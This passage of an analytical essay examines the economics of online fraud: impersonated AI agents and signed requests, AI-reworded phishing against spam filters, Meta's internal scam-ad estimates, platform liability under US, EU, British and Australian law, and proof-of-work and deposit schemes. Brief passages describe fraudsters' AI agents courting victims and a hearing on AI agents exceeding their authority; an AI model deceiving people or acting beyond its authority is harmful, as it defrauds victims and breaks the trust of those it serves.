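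A failed company has an obvious reason to blame bots, and Mezzell also said, in a published statement carried by the Daily Dot, that Digg had not found its market. Still, a relaunched site is unusually exposed to bots. All its accounts are new, so account age can't separate honest users from bots. It has few real votes to outweigh fake ones, and it can't risk losing many real users to an overzealous filter. Digg was also worth spamming from the first day because its old address had kept its reputation. The site returned in May to collect AI news, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

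### Signed identification for honest agents

Websites increasingly need to recognise agents that they want to admit, such as shopping assistants. A site usually identifies a visitor from a line of text that the visitor's own software sends, so any bot can claim to be ChatGPT. When DataDome (2026) visited about 700,000 sites under a false ChatGPT-style name, 79.7% let it in. Google's Gary Illyes says that AI has made such impersonation worse (Schwartz, 2026, *Gary Illyes From Google*).

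Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signed requests, makes agents harder to impersonate. The company that runs an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce the signature.

Signing also eases the base-rate problem. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 automated visits, of which 100 are abusive, and uses the filter that is right 99% of the time. It flags 99 abusive visits and 99 honest ones. If nine tenths of the honest visits carry a signature from a company the shop trusts, only 990 honest visits still go through the filter, which flags about ten of them. The share of flagged visits that are abusive rises from 50% to 91%. If only a fifth of the honest visits are signed, the share rises to 56%. DataDome found that 80%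 of AI agents did not identify themselves properly, so shops cannot yet get most of this benefit.

A valid signature shows which company runs an agent but not what the agent's user wants. A fraudster can use the same shopping agent as an honest customer. The shop can complain to the agent's company, which can close the fraudster's account, but that company then has to tell fraudsters from honest users itself. A bot can also skip the signature and pose as a human visitor, since people don't sign their requests. Anyone can create a signing key, so somebody has to decide which keys to trust, and trusting only a few large companies would shut out small developers.

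### Whether cheap writing must defeat the filters

Pessimists argue that defenders are bound to lose. Operators can generate new text for almost nothing and test it privately before sending it. They profit from a handful of successes, while filters have to judge billions of messages without blocking many legitimate ones. Some research supports this view. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a test in which several detectors, including Gmail's spam filter, were substantially less accurate on phishing emails that a language model had reworded.

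A large filter learns from all its users' mail at once. Suppose one recipient in 500 reports a scam, and the email provider blocks anything that collects ten reports. An email that never changes reaches about 5,000 inboxes. If a model rewords every copy, no single wording collects ten reports. But if every copy leads to the same payment page, the reports count against the page, and the campaign still ends after about 5,000 inboxes. At one $200 payment per 1,000 delivered emails, the operator earns $1,000 before the provider blocks the page, and can continue only if a new page costs less than that. If the provider acted after two reports, the operator would earn only $200 per page.

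The provider's size affects this calculation. A small provider whose users receive only 3,000 of the emails gets six reports and never acts. The Storm researchers saw the same difference between large and small providers in 2008.

The large email filters appear to have held up against several years of AI-written spam. Google claimed to block 99.9% of spam and phishing years before ChatGPT existed, and its *Email that keeps your private information safe* still gives that figure, along with nearly 10 million blocked messages a minute. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, reports that a new language model blocks 20% more spam and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. Users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than a year earlier. Operators were already varying their material long before AI-written spam. In a paper for business customers, Google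 notes that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next.

All of these figures come from Google, and the 99.9% is too coarse to rule out a large decline in filtering. A drop from 99.99% to 99.91% would let through nine times as much spam without changing the claim. A fall in reports could also mean that scams had become harder to recognise. But anyone with an inbox would have noticed if filtering had collapsed, and it hasn't. Asaf Cidon of Columbia, who worked on the Barracuda study, told Shein that AI-written spam was not a worry as long as it remained text.

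Shared learning protects against campaigns that reach many people. An agent that courts one widower for six weeks may send him messages that nobody else sees, and he is unlikely to report them while he believes the romance is real. The provider's best chance of catching the agent is to detect something it reuses with other targets, such as a phone number, an investment site or the account that receives the money.

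## Platform incentives and platform liability

An email provider that lets spam through annoys its users and earns nothing from the spam, so it has its own reasons to filter. But most of the cost of spam falls on people outside the trade. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $100 of damage for every dollar earned. By comparison, a thief who sells a $20,000 car for $2,000 does $10 of damage for every dollar he earns.

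The revenue estimate draws on research by computer scientists who had infiltrated spam operations, as Kanich and colleagues did with the Storm botnet. Rao and Reiley's cost estimate includes the time people spent on junk mail, the important messages they lost in the junk folder, filtering services, and server hardware. Hardware is included because providers needed more than five times the capacity they would have needed without spam.

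The ratio of spam's cost to its earnings is rough. A passage from the article, quoted in the New Statesman, gives $20 billion as the worldwide cost, not the American one, and other authors often cited $50 billion. Spread over about 310 million Americans, $20 billion is $65 a person per year, or 18 cents a day. Someone who earns $20 an hour makes that in about half a minute, and people may disagree about whether to count such small amounts of time. But even if the true cost were a tenth of the estimate, spam would have cost ten times what it earned.

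A measure that cut spam by a tenth might save recipients as much as $2 billion a year and cost spammers $20 million. No single recipient would gain enough to pay for it, so intermediaries decide whether to adopt it. A platform that sells advertising has a weaker motive to do so than an email provider, because fraudsters are also its customers.

### When tolerating a scam pays

A platform gains by removing a fraudulent advertiser only if

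*p* × *F* + *T* > *A* + *K*

Here *A* is the ad income the platform gives up and *K* is the cost of finding and removing the advertiser. *T* is the income it loses if annoyed users and honest advertisers leave. *F* is the size of a possible fine and *p* is the chance of having to pay it. The formula does not include the victims' losses.

Suppose a fraudster spends $10,000 advertising a fake investment scheme on a platform and takes $30,000 from the people who click. Finding and removing him would cost the platform $200. If he stays, the platform loses $1,000 in other income from annoyed users, and its expected fines rise by $1,000. If it removes him, it may lose less than $10,000 in ad revenue, because it sells ad space by auction and the next-highest bidder takes his place.

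| Situation | Cost of removing him | Cost of keeping him | Cheaper for the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else buys the ad space | $10,200 | $2,000 | Keep |
| Honest advertisers pay $8,000 for the space | $2,200 | $2,000 | Keep, narrowly |
| Honest advertisers pay $8,000, and the platform must repay a tenth of the victims' losses | $2,200 | $5,000 | Remove |

If nobody else wanted the space, the platform would have to repay more than 27% of the losses before removing the scammer became cheaper than keeping him. Headlines about what a platform "earns from scams" leave out the income it could get by selling the same space to someone else, which matters a great deal.

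### Meta's internal estimates

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has made some of these calculations itself. In November 2025, Reuters published an article by Jeff Horwitz about a cache of internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the article alongside a later investigation.

In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products, would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. By a narrower estimate, users saw about 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and these ads earned Meta about $7 billion a year. That works out to $1.28 per thousand ads shown, a plausible price for ads sold by auction.

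Meta's systems banned an advertiser only if they were at least 95% certain of fraud. Under the rule for closing accounts, that threshold is right for a platform that considers a wrongful ban 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in place. Google's system for closing AI-made video channels is about as cautious, but it sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. Meta instead kept selling ads to suspected fraudsters and charged them more.

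Caution about wrongly blocking advertisers also explains less once an advertiser has been flagged many times. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, and some large spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. If each flag had a 50% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all eight were wrong would be one in 256.

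Meta called the higher prices "penalty bids". They work like a tax on suspected fraud that the platform collects. Suppose a fraudster pays $10 per thousand ads and takes $15 from the people who see them. A 30% surcharge cuts his profit from $5 to $2, and a 60% surcharge makes him lose money, so he stops. Someone who takes $100 per thousand ads keeps most of his profit under either surcharge, so the policy removes only the less profitable frauds. Honest advertisers who are wrongly flagged also pay the surcharge. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly in tests, which suggests that some fraudsters stopped advertising.

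In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion, and it included revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Some evidence supports his account. Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had brought in $67 million a month, so removing them would have used up the allowance in about two months unless other advertisers bought the space. Meta also aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams, gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 5.8% in 2027, which a team strictly limited to 0.15% could hardly have done alone.

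### A crackdown and its reversal

The later Reuters investigation, by Horwitz and Engen Tham, reports that Chinese companies, which cannot reach their own public through Facebook, spent more than $18 billion on Meta's ads in 2024 to reach people elsewhere. Meta calculated that about 19% of that money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta's staff called China its top "scam exporting nation".

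Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and the share fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. After Mark Zuckerberg gave his views on strategy, the company asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure, and that he had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

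These are internal estimates, and the share can also change when honest advertisers spend more or less. But it rose after the team closed, so the team probably caused much of the fall. Meta could evidently halve this kind of advertising within months, and the advertisers came back nearly as fast when it stopped trying.

By 2023, Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who messaged them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Meta earned no ad fees from those messages, so the cost of handling the reports, *K* in the formula, explains this better than ad income does. In one case, hackers took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. By her estimate, Meta received more than 100 reports before it acted. By then, a former army officer who trusted her had lost C$40,000,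 and at least four other military colleagues had also lost money.

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found the true figure to be lower, but he would not give it. If the true share of revenue were half the estimate, it would still come to about $8 billion a year. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, though people may also report less when nobody answers them. The removals are hard to interpret without knowing how many scam ads got through.

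### Fines against income

Meta expected regulators to fine it for scam ads, and one document put the penalties at up to $1 billion. Another, from November 2024, estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a public figure or well-known brand. The document concluded that this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

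That comparison treats all the income as money Meta would lose by removing the ads. Its actual loss would depend on what honest advertisers would pay for the same space. The table assumes that a single $1 billion fine settles three years of conduct, during which the risky ads earned $21 billion.

| Share of the income that honest advertisers would replace | Gain from keeping the ads for three years | Gain after the fine |
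|---|---|---|
| None | $21 billion | $20 billion |
| 80% | $4.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 95% | $1.05 billion | $0.05 billion |

Meta has told investors that its efforts against illicit advertising reduce its revenue, so other ads do not fully replace the revenue lost from illicit ones. Unless they replace nearly all of it, a $1 billion fine costs less than compliance.

According to the documents, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to, and focused on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. Stone denied that this was company policy. If the documents are right, the threat of a penalty changes what a platform does, but only where the threat is real. A fraudster whom Meta removes from one country's feeds can then advertise in another.

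### Section 230 and the American suits

Victims who sue platforms in the United States must overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content provided by others. Congress wanted to protect services that moderate imperfectly, because they might otherwise have stopped moderating to avoid liability for whatever they missed. The protection covers paid ads as well as ordinary posts.

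Section 230 does not cover content that a service helped to create, and it does not release a service from its own promises. Plaintiffs have tried to fit their cases into one of these exceptions. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about scam ads, a federal appeals court let users pursue a claim that Meta had broken its terms of service, but not claims that rested only on Meta's role as publisher.

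Plaintiffs suing over scam ads have mostly lost so far. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out a suit over fraudulent property ads in June. Investors also sued, alleging that Meta's AI tools had enabled "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a share and then sell their own holdings at the inflated price. Their suits failed on grounds unrelated to Section 230. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a California judge found the investors' state-law claims barred by federal securities law. A similar ruling ended two more proposed class actions, over nearly $30 million in losses, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

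Under federal securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue those who aid a fraud, but private investors cannot. The documents that Reuters saw mention an SEC investigation of Meta. That investigation may therefore matter more to investors than their own lawsuits.

Financial advisers whose faces appeared in fake investment ads have also sued Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). At an August hearing in what appears to be the same case, the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

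Two other disputes concern how much Meta owes its users. The Consumer Federation of America, which is also suing, argues that Section 230 does not grant the "sweeping immunity" that Meta wants, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). In MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026), users tell a federal appeals court that Meta has the capacity to keep scammers off its platform. Meta answers such claims by saying that its terms never promised the "impossible task" of shielding every user from misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). That is a fair reading of most terms of service, but it doesn't settle whether Meta did as much as it had promised. The fall and rise of Chinese scam ads supports the users' claim about Meta's capacity, since Meta could cut the ads by half, though not to zero.

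Rhode Island sued Meta in state court on 22 October 2026 over its alleged tolerance of scam advertising (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). The state alleges that Meta profited from the ads and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The second allegation matters most, because Section 230 also blocks state-law claims that conflict with it. A court could decide that an ad partly written by Meta's tools was no longer wholly someone else's content. The securities rulings left that question unanswered, and it will come up more often as advertisers let a platform's AI write their text and choose their pictures.

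### The European accusation against Meta

EU law also protects a host that doesn't know about illegal content, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. But the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In a preliminary finding on 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to do this for scam ads, saying that millions of deceptive ads had appeared billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

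The Commission's complaint concerns Meta's precautions, so the Commission does not have to prove fault for each ad. It says Meta did not properly assess familiar tactics, such as AI-made videos in which a public figure seems to have profited from an investment. It also says Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, often automatically, and gave users poor reporting tools. Its suggested remedies include verifying advertisers, training reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks.

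Meta "firmly" rejected the European Commission's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which relays the Associated Press. Meta can now inspect the Commission's file and reply. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue was $90 billion in half a year, and at that rate the maximum fine would be about $11 billion, or eleven times the penalties the company had expected.

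The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024, 32 months earlier. At $7 billion a year, the riskier scam ads would have earned Meta nearly $19 billion worldwide in that time. If a quarter of that came from the EU, which is only a guess, they grossed Meta under $5 billion there. The maximum fine would make tolerating the ads unprofitable, even if Meta thought it had only an even chance of paying it. Meta expected to pay less, which suggests it did not think regulators would come near the maximum. The fine would go to the EU budget, so scam victims would get nothing from it.

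### When a platform must repay a bank

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation deals with victims' money. Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December 2026, and a final vote is due on 14 December. Governments had already adopted the text by 27 votes to none, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Its main rules apply 21 months after it enters into force, so they are unlikely to apply before late 2028.

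The regulation requires banks to refund a customer who made a payment because a fraudster posed as the customer's bank through a channel that seemed to belong to it. The agreed text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), requires the customer to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or to justify a refusal, and it must prove gross negligence if it refuses on that ground. The legislators rejected a general right to refunds, which they thought would cost banks too much and make customers less careful.

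Platforms come in one step later. The law firm Freshfields says that negotiators discussed wider liability for large technology companies but kept only a bank's right to recover its losses from a hosting service. PYMNTS, a payments news site, describes the condition as hosting fraudulent financial content and failing to remove it after notice. A platform therefore has to repay a bank only if all of the following hold:

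- the bank has lost money by refunding a customer
- the fraud arose from illegal content that the platform stored
- the platform had notice of that content and left it up

The combination excludes a lot of common fraud.

| Fraud | Must the bank refund the customer? | Can the bank recover the money from a platform? |
|---|---|---|
| A caller shows the bank's number and talks the customer into a transfer | Yes | No, because no host stored the deception |
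| An ad leads to a copy of the bank's website, which steals the customer's login, and the thief makes a payment | Yes | Yes, if the platform had notice of the content and left it up |
| An ad with a fake video of a politician persuades the customer to pay into an "investment" | Normally no | No, because the bank has refunded nothing |
| A seller on a marketplace takes a delivery fee for furniture that does not exist | Normally no | No, for the same reason |

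The Commission cites the fake video of a politician as an example of what Meta failed to deal with, but under the refund rule the victim would normally bear the whole loss. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) likewise notes that the rule excludes payments to someone posing as a relative, a courier or an investment adviser. A bank may also owe money if it fails to check a payee's name or to stop a suspicious payment, according to Binar, a technology vendor.

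The notice requirement is the other weak point. The regulation requires banks to notify a host when a payment fraud began with a specific item online. Suppose an ad leads five customers a day to a fake banking site, each loses €2,000, and their banks refund them. If a bank notifies the platform after three days and the ad stays up for seven more, the banks can claim the last €70,000 but not the first €30,000. If the platform removes the ad on the day of the notice, it owes nothing, and the scam's operator can put up a differently worded one. An AI model can write the new ad for a fraction of a cent, whereas each notice takes a bank employee's time. Liability that starts afresh with every ad is therefore weakest against repeatedly reworded ads, which AI makes cheap. Courts could partly fix this by treating a notice about one ad as notice of the advertiser's whole campaign.

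A platform cannot use its own rules as a defence, because the test is whether the content is illegal. In 2024 police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and job ads from people falsely claiming to represent large technology firms.

The regulation also requires very large platforms and search engines to obtain the advertiser's licence or registration number before they sell ads for regulated financial services. They must make reasonable attempts to check the number against public registers with automated tools, but they need not monitor everything advertisers sell. This could stop crude investment scams, but it will do less about advertisers who don't admit to selling a financial service, or who use a real firm's details, unless the platform also checks who is behind the account.

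### Britain and Australia

Britain goes further than the EU on refunds but does not make platforms contribute. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into a domestic transfer, whoever the fraudster pretends to be. The limit is £85,000 per case, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The receiving bank's share gives it a reason to look for money mules among its customers.

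The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, reported that victims got back 86% of the money lost to covered scams in the first three months. The rule's effect on the amount of fraud is much less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted about a fifth fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but the amount lost fell by only about 2%, and the rule applied for only the last twelve weeks of 2024. In the first half of 2025, the number of cases fell again from a year earlier, but the amount lost rose by about 12%. Refunds move losses from victims to banks, and they reduce total losses only if banks find ways to stop scam payments.

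British banks complain that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere. A regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. The refund rule charges platforms nothing for these frauds. The Online Safety Act 2023 includes a duty for the largest services to keep out fraudulent ads, which the communications regulator Ofcom can enforce with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Like the European fines, these would not go to victims or their banks.

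Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, allows the government to impose duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms. These companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and face fines of more than A$50 million for serious failures. A victim can claim compensation from a company that broke its duties but has no automatic right to a refund. The law treats platforms and banks more equally than the British rule does, but a victim may have to show whether the bank, the phone company or the platform failed.

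It is too early to judge the law by its results. Australians reported losing about A$2 billion to scams in 2024, about a quarter less than in 2023, but that drop came before the law. Losses can therefore fall without liability when banks, phone companies and the authorities cooperate, or perhaps when fraudsters find easier targets abroad.

### The case for making platforms pay

The main argument for platform liability is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. With a fraudulent advert, that is probably the platform, because it can see the account that placed the advert, similar accounts and complaints, while the victim sees only the advert.

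That argument depends on platforms being able to prevent a good share of the fraud. Meta's results in China are strong evidence that they can, though the results cover only one company and one group of advertisers. Liability can be fair even though, as Meta rightly says, no platform can stop every scam. Banks can fairly be made to refund card thefts they couldn't prevent, and they treat those losses as a cost of business. A milder rule would make a platform pay only if it had failed to take reasonable steps, but it would lead to long arguments about what was reasonable.

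The case for liability also depends on platforms not doing enough without it. Email providers are a good counterexample, because they built strong filters without anyone suing them. Stone similarly says that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scams on Meta's platforms. But email users blame their provider for spam and can switch to another, while victims of investment scams blame the fraudster or themselves. Email providers also lose nothing when they block spammers. Meta's targets imply that it was willing to get 5.8% of its 2027 revenue from scams and banned goods, and it is hard to believe it would have chosen that figure if it had been paying for the losses.

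Fines might instead give platforms the motive they lack to prevent fraud, but a regulator has to win a long case first, and the size of the fine may have little to do with the harm. If platforms had to repay losses, the amount they owed would grow with every victim, and they would see the bill each month. Repayment would also help with small frauds. A victim is unlikely to sue over a $35 delivery fee, but a bank could combine 10,000 of these losses into one claim.

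The most serious objection to platform liability is that it could lead platforms to ban too many honest advertisers. Suppose that leaving a fraudster in place costs a platform $50 and his victims $10,000. Banning an honest advertiser costs the platform $1,000 in lost business and the advertiser $6,000 in lost sales. The table shows how sure the platform should be of fraud before it bans someone, depending on whose losses it counts.

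| Losses the platform counts | Certainty needed for a ban |
|---|---|
| Only its own | 95% |
| Its own and a tenth of the victims' losses | 49% |
| Its own and all of the victims' losses | 9% |
| Everyone's, including the honest advertiser's | 41% |

The amounts are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Under full liability, the platform accounts for victims' losses but not for those of the honest businesses it bans, so it bans far too readily. In this example, making it repay a tenth of victims' losses brings its threshold for banning close to the right level. A right to a quick appeal, or compensation for wrongful bans, would have a similar effect and would let lawmakers make the platform repay a larger share of the losses.

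Small advertisers have a separate complaint, that verification costs about the same however much they spend. If it costs $30 in fees and time, it adds 30% to the budget of a bakery that spends $100 a year on ads, and 0.03% to that of a shop chain that spends $100,000. Exempting small accounts would help the bakery, but scam operators could then avoid checks by spreading their spending over many small accounts. The EU's approach, which requires a check only for financial services, spares the bakery without letting investment scammers avoid checks by using small accounts, but it doesn't cover fake shops.

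Identity checks also require people to give their documents to companies that may lose them. This matters less for advertisers, who usually want customers to know who they are, although a campaign group in a repressive country may have good reason to advertise anonymously. Checks can also fail when operators pay to use other people's names, or when the advertiser lives beyond the reach of any court. A quarter of Meta's ads for scams and banned products come from China, so prosecution will often be impractical, and the checks would work mainly by making banned accounts harder to replace.

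Some fear that refunds will make victims careless, and Britain and the EU both deal with this by excluding cases of gross negligence. The concern hardly applies to a bank's claim against a platform, because the customer is in the same position whether or not the bank recovers the money.

On balance, there is a good case for partial liability but a weak one for full liability. A reasonable compromise would make a platform repay a share of the losses caused by advertisers whose identity it never checked, even if it had no notice of the particular ad. The platform could then decide whether a small advertiser such as a bakery was worth the risk, instead of having to verify everyone. Small platforms would need a lower share or an exemption, and some fraud would move to them.

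### Whether the makers of AI agents are liable

None of these rules targets companies whose AI models write scams. The EU's repayment rule covers companies that store illegal content, so it does not cover a company whose model chats with victims through someone else's messaging service. The EU ban on manipulative AI may cover a system built to exploit people, but it would be hard to apply to a general assistant that an operator has told to sell furniture. In Britain, banks pay for refunds. The Australian law applies only to the sectors it names, so the government would have to add AI companies.

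American law is less settled. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for information provided by someone else, and a model's own sentences may not qualify. The model's maker could therefore have less protection than Facebook does, although a victim would still have to show that the maker broke a law and that the model caused the loss.

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on agents that work for honest users. PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reports on a House hearing on 2 December, where members asked who should pay when an AI agent exceeds its authority. The payments company FIS told them to look to existing payment rules. Those rules can settle what happens when a shopping assistant buys six pairs of boots instead of one, but they don't help someone whom a fraudster's agent has persuaded to send the money himself.

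AI developers that run their models on their own servers are somewhat like platforms, because they can see one customer holding the same conversation with 5,000 strangers. Making them liable for ignoring this could be worthwhile, but it would not affect operators who download a model's weights and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do.

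## Raising the operator's costs

A fraudster who runs an AI model on his own machine still has to send his messages through somebody else's network, which can charge him for each one. Engineers and regulators have also tried requiring computing time, a few seconds of human effort, or a working phone number.

### What a charge has to do

A per-message charge stops abuse if it is higher than the profit on an abusive message, and it is tolerable if it is lower than what an honest message is worth to its sender. In the parcel-fee example, each text brings in 12 cents and costs six, so an extra seven cents would make the scam lose money. A dentist would still pay seven cents to remind a patient of an appointment, but two friends who exchange a hundred texts a day would stop because it would cost them $7 a day.

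A flat charge per message rarely works. A good charge costs the operator much more than it costs an honest sender, and a charge on each new account can do this. Someone who keeps an account for ten years hardly notices paying 29 cents to open it, but an operator who loses an account after every ten conversations pays 2.9 cents per conversation.

Some abuse earns so much that any charge high enough to stop it would also stop most honest senders. If an investment scam takes $20,000 from one target in 1,000, it earns $20 per target, and few honest strangers would pay that much to start a conversation. Charges work best against abuse that makes a tiny profit on each of many messages.

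To judge whether a charge worked, we need to know whether total abuse fell, whether it moved to another channel, country or method, and whether the fall lasted once operators had time to adapt. A phone company that halves scam texts has achieved little if the same scammers now send them through a messaging app. Few measures tried so far have good figures on all three.

### Making computers pay

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle for each email. The best-known version of this "proof of work" is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently and published in 1997. The sender's software combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and puts them through a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of ones and zeros. It keeps changing the number until the string starts with enough zeros. Each extra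 zero doubles the average number of attempts, so a string with 20 leading zeros takes about a million. The recipient can check the answer in one attempt. Because the address is part of the puzzle, a spammer can't use one solution for many recipients.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They first estimated how much email honest people send. In mid-2004 the world sent about 47 billion spam emails and 25 billion legitimate ones a day. They excluded the 40% of legitimate email that went through mailing lists and divided the rest among 260 million connected computers, which gave about 60 emails a day per computer.

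They then considered a spammer who buys his own computers. Each cost about $1 a day to own, power and connect, and spammers charged their clients about 0.005 cents an email, so a computer had to send 20,000 emails a day to pay for itself. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would limit it to that number. But if spam became scarcer, its price would rise. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents an email, which a client who made one sale per 33,000 emails could afford if the margin on each sale was $33. At that price, a spammer who also wanted a dollar a day in wages from each computer would need to send only 2,000 emails a day from it, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

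Many spammers used hijacked computers instead of buying their own. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million infected machines, and aimed to cut spam to 1% of legitimate email, or 250 million messages a day. Meeting that target would limit each machine to 250 messages a day, so the puzzle for each message would have to take 346 seconds.

To see whom these limits would affect, they examined one day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

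| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin over the average honest sender | 8 times | 4 times |
| Customers over the limit in a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers over the limit in some hour | 5% | 13% |

The margin in the first column allows for spammers buying computers that run four times as fast as ordinary ones. The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machine can work all night, while many people switch on a computer and send a batch of emails at once.

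The 1% target was strict. With the 43-second puzzle, a million hijacked machines could send two billion spam emails a day, about 8% of the volume of legitimate email. That would have been far less than in 2004, when spam outnumbered legitimate email. But Laurie and Clayton noted that the best commercial filters had already cut the spam people received to 6% of their legitimate email, without making anyone's computer work for 43 seconds per message.

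The Storm figures from 2008 suggest that proof of work would have worked against spammers who paid for their computers. At $3.93 per million emails, a computer that cost $1 a day would have had to send about 254,000 emails a day to cover its cost, so a puzzle that took about a third of a second per email would have removed the profit. But Storm's owners paid nothing for their victims' electricity, so even with a 43-second puzzle, each infected machine could have earned them 0.8 cents a day. According to CircleID, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable.

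Adam Back replied that he was using Hashcash only to help honest email get past filters and did not require it of everyone. Another proposal required the work only for the first email to a stranger, which would have spared people who repeatedly email the same colleagues. In *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) accepted that such schemes might change the calculation but said they brought many complications. No large email provider ever required proof of work, so there are no before-and-after figures for spam.

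The idea returned in 2025, when the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, free software that puts a Hashcash-style puzzle in front of a website. It is meant to keep out crawlers that collect text for AI companies and can overload small sites. At its usual setting, the puzzle takes about 65,000 attempts to solve. A server that makes two million attempts a second would solve it in a thirtieth of a second, and if the server costs two cents an hour, a dollar buys more than five million solutions. One solution normally admits a visitor for a week.

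Solving an Anubis puzzle costs a crawler's operator almost nothing. Site owners still reported that Anubis kept many crawlers out, probably because the crawlers' programmers had not written code to solve the puzzles. Once someone writes that code, the obstacle disappears. In August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg, which had relied on Anubis for months, reported that crawlers had started solving the puzzles.

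### A deposit for the reader's attention

A refundable deposit can separate honest from abusive senders even if both put down the same amount. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed an "attention bond" for first messages between strangers. The recipient sets the amount and the sender deposits it. After reading the message, the recipient either keeps the money or returns it.

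With a five-cent bond, a freelance designer who writes to 200 firms that might need her loses $1 if a tenth of them keep the money. A flat charge of five cents per email would cost her $10. A pill spammer who writes to a million people loses $49,500 if 99% of them keep the money. Storm's owners earned about $4 per million emails.

Loder and colleagues argue that bonds could sometimes do better than even a perfect filter. A market researcher's questionnaire may annoy the recipient but be worth 50 cents to the researcher. A filter that served the recipient perfectly would block it. With a bond, the researcher can let the recipient keep the money, and both are better off.

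Recipients could keep every bond, including those of senders they were glad to hear from, but Loder and colleagues suggest that some would return the money to show that they want to continue the conversation, or to build a reputation that attracts more good offers. They concede that recipients could still overcharge, and that deciding how much to ask for could be complicated. Their argument is based on a mathematical model rather than a trial.

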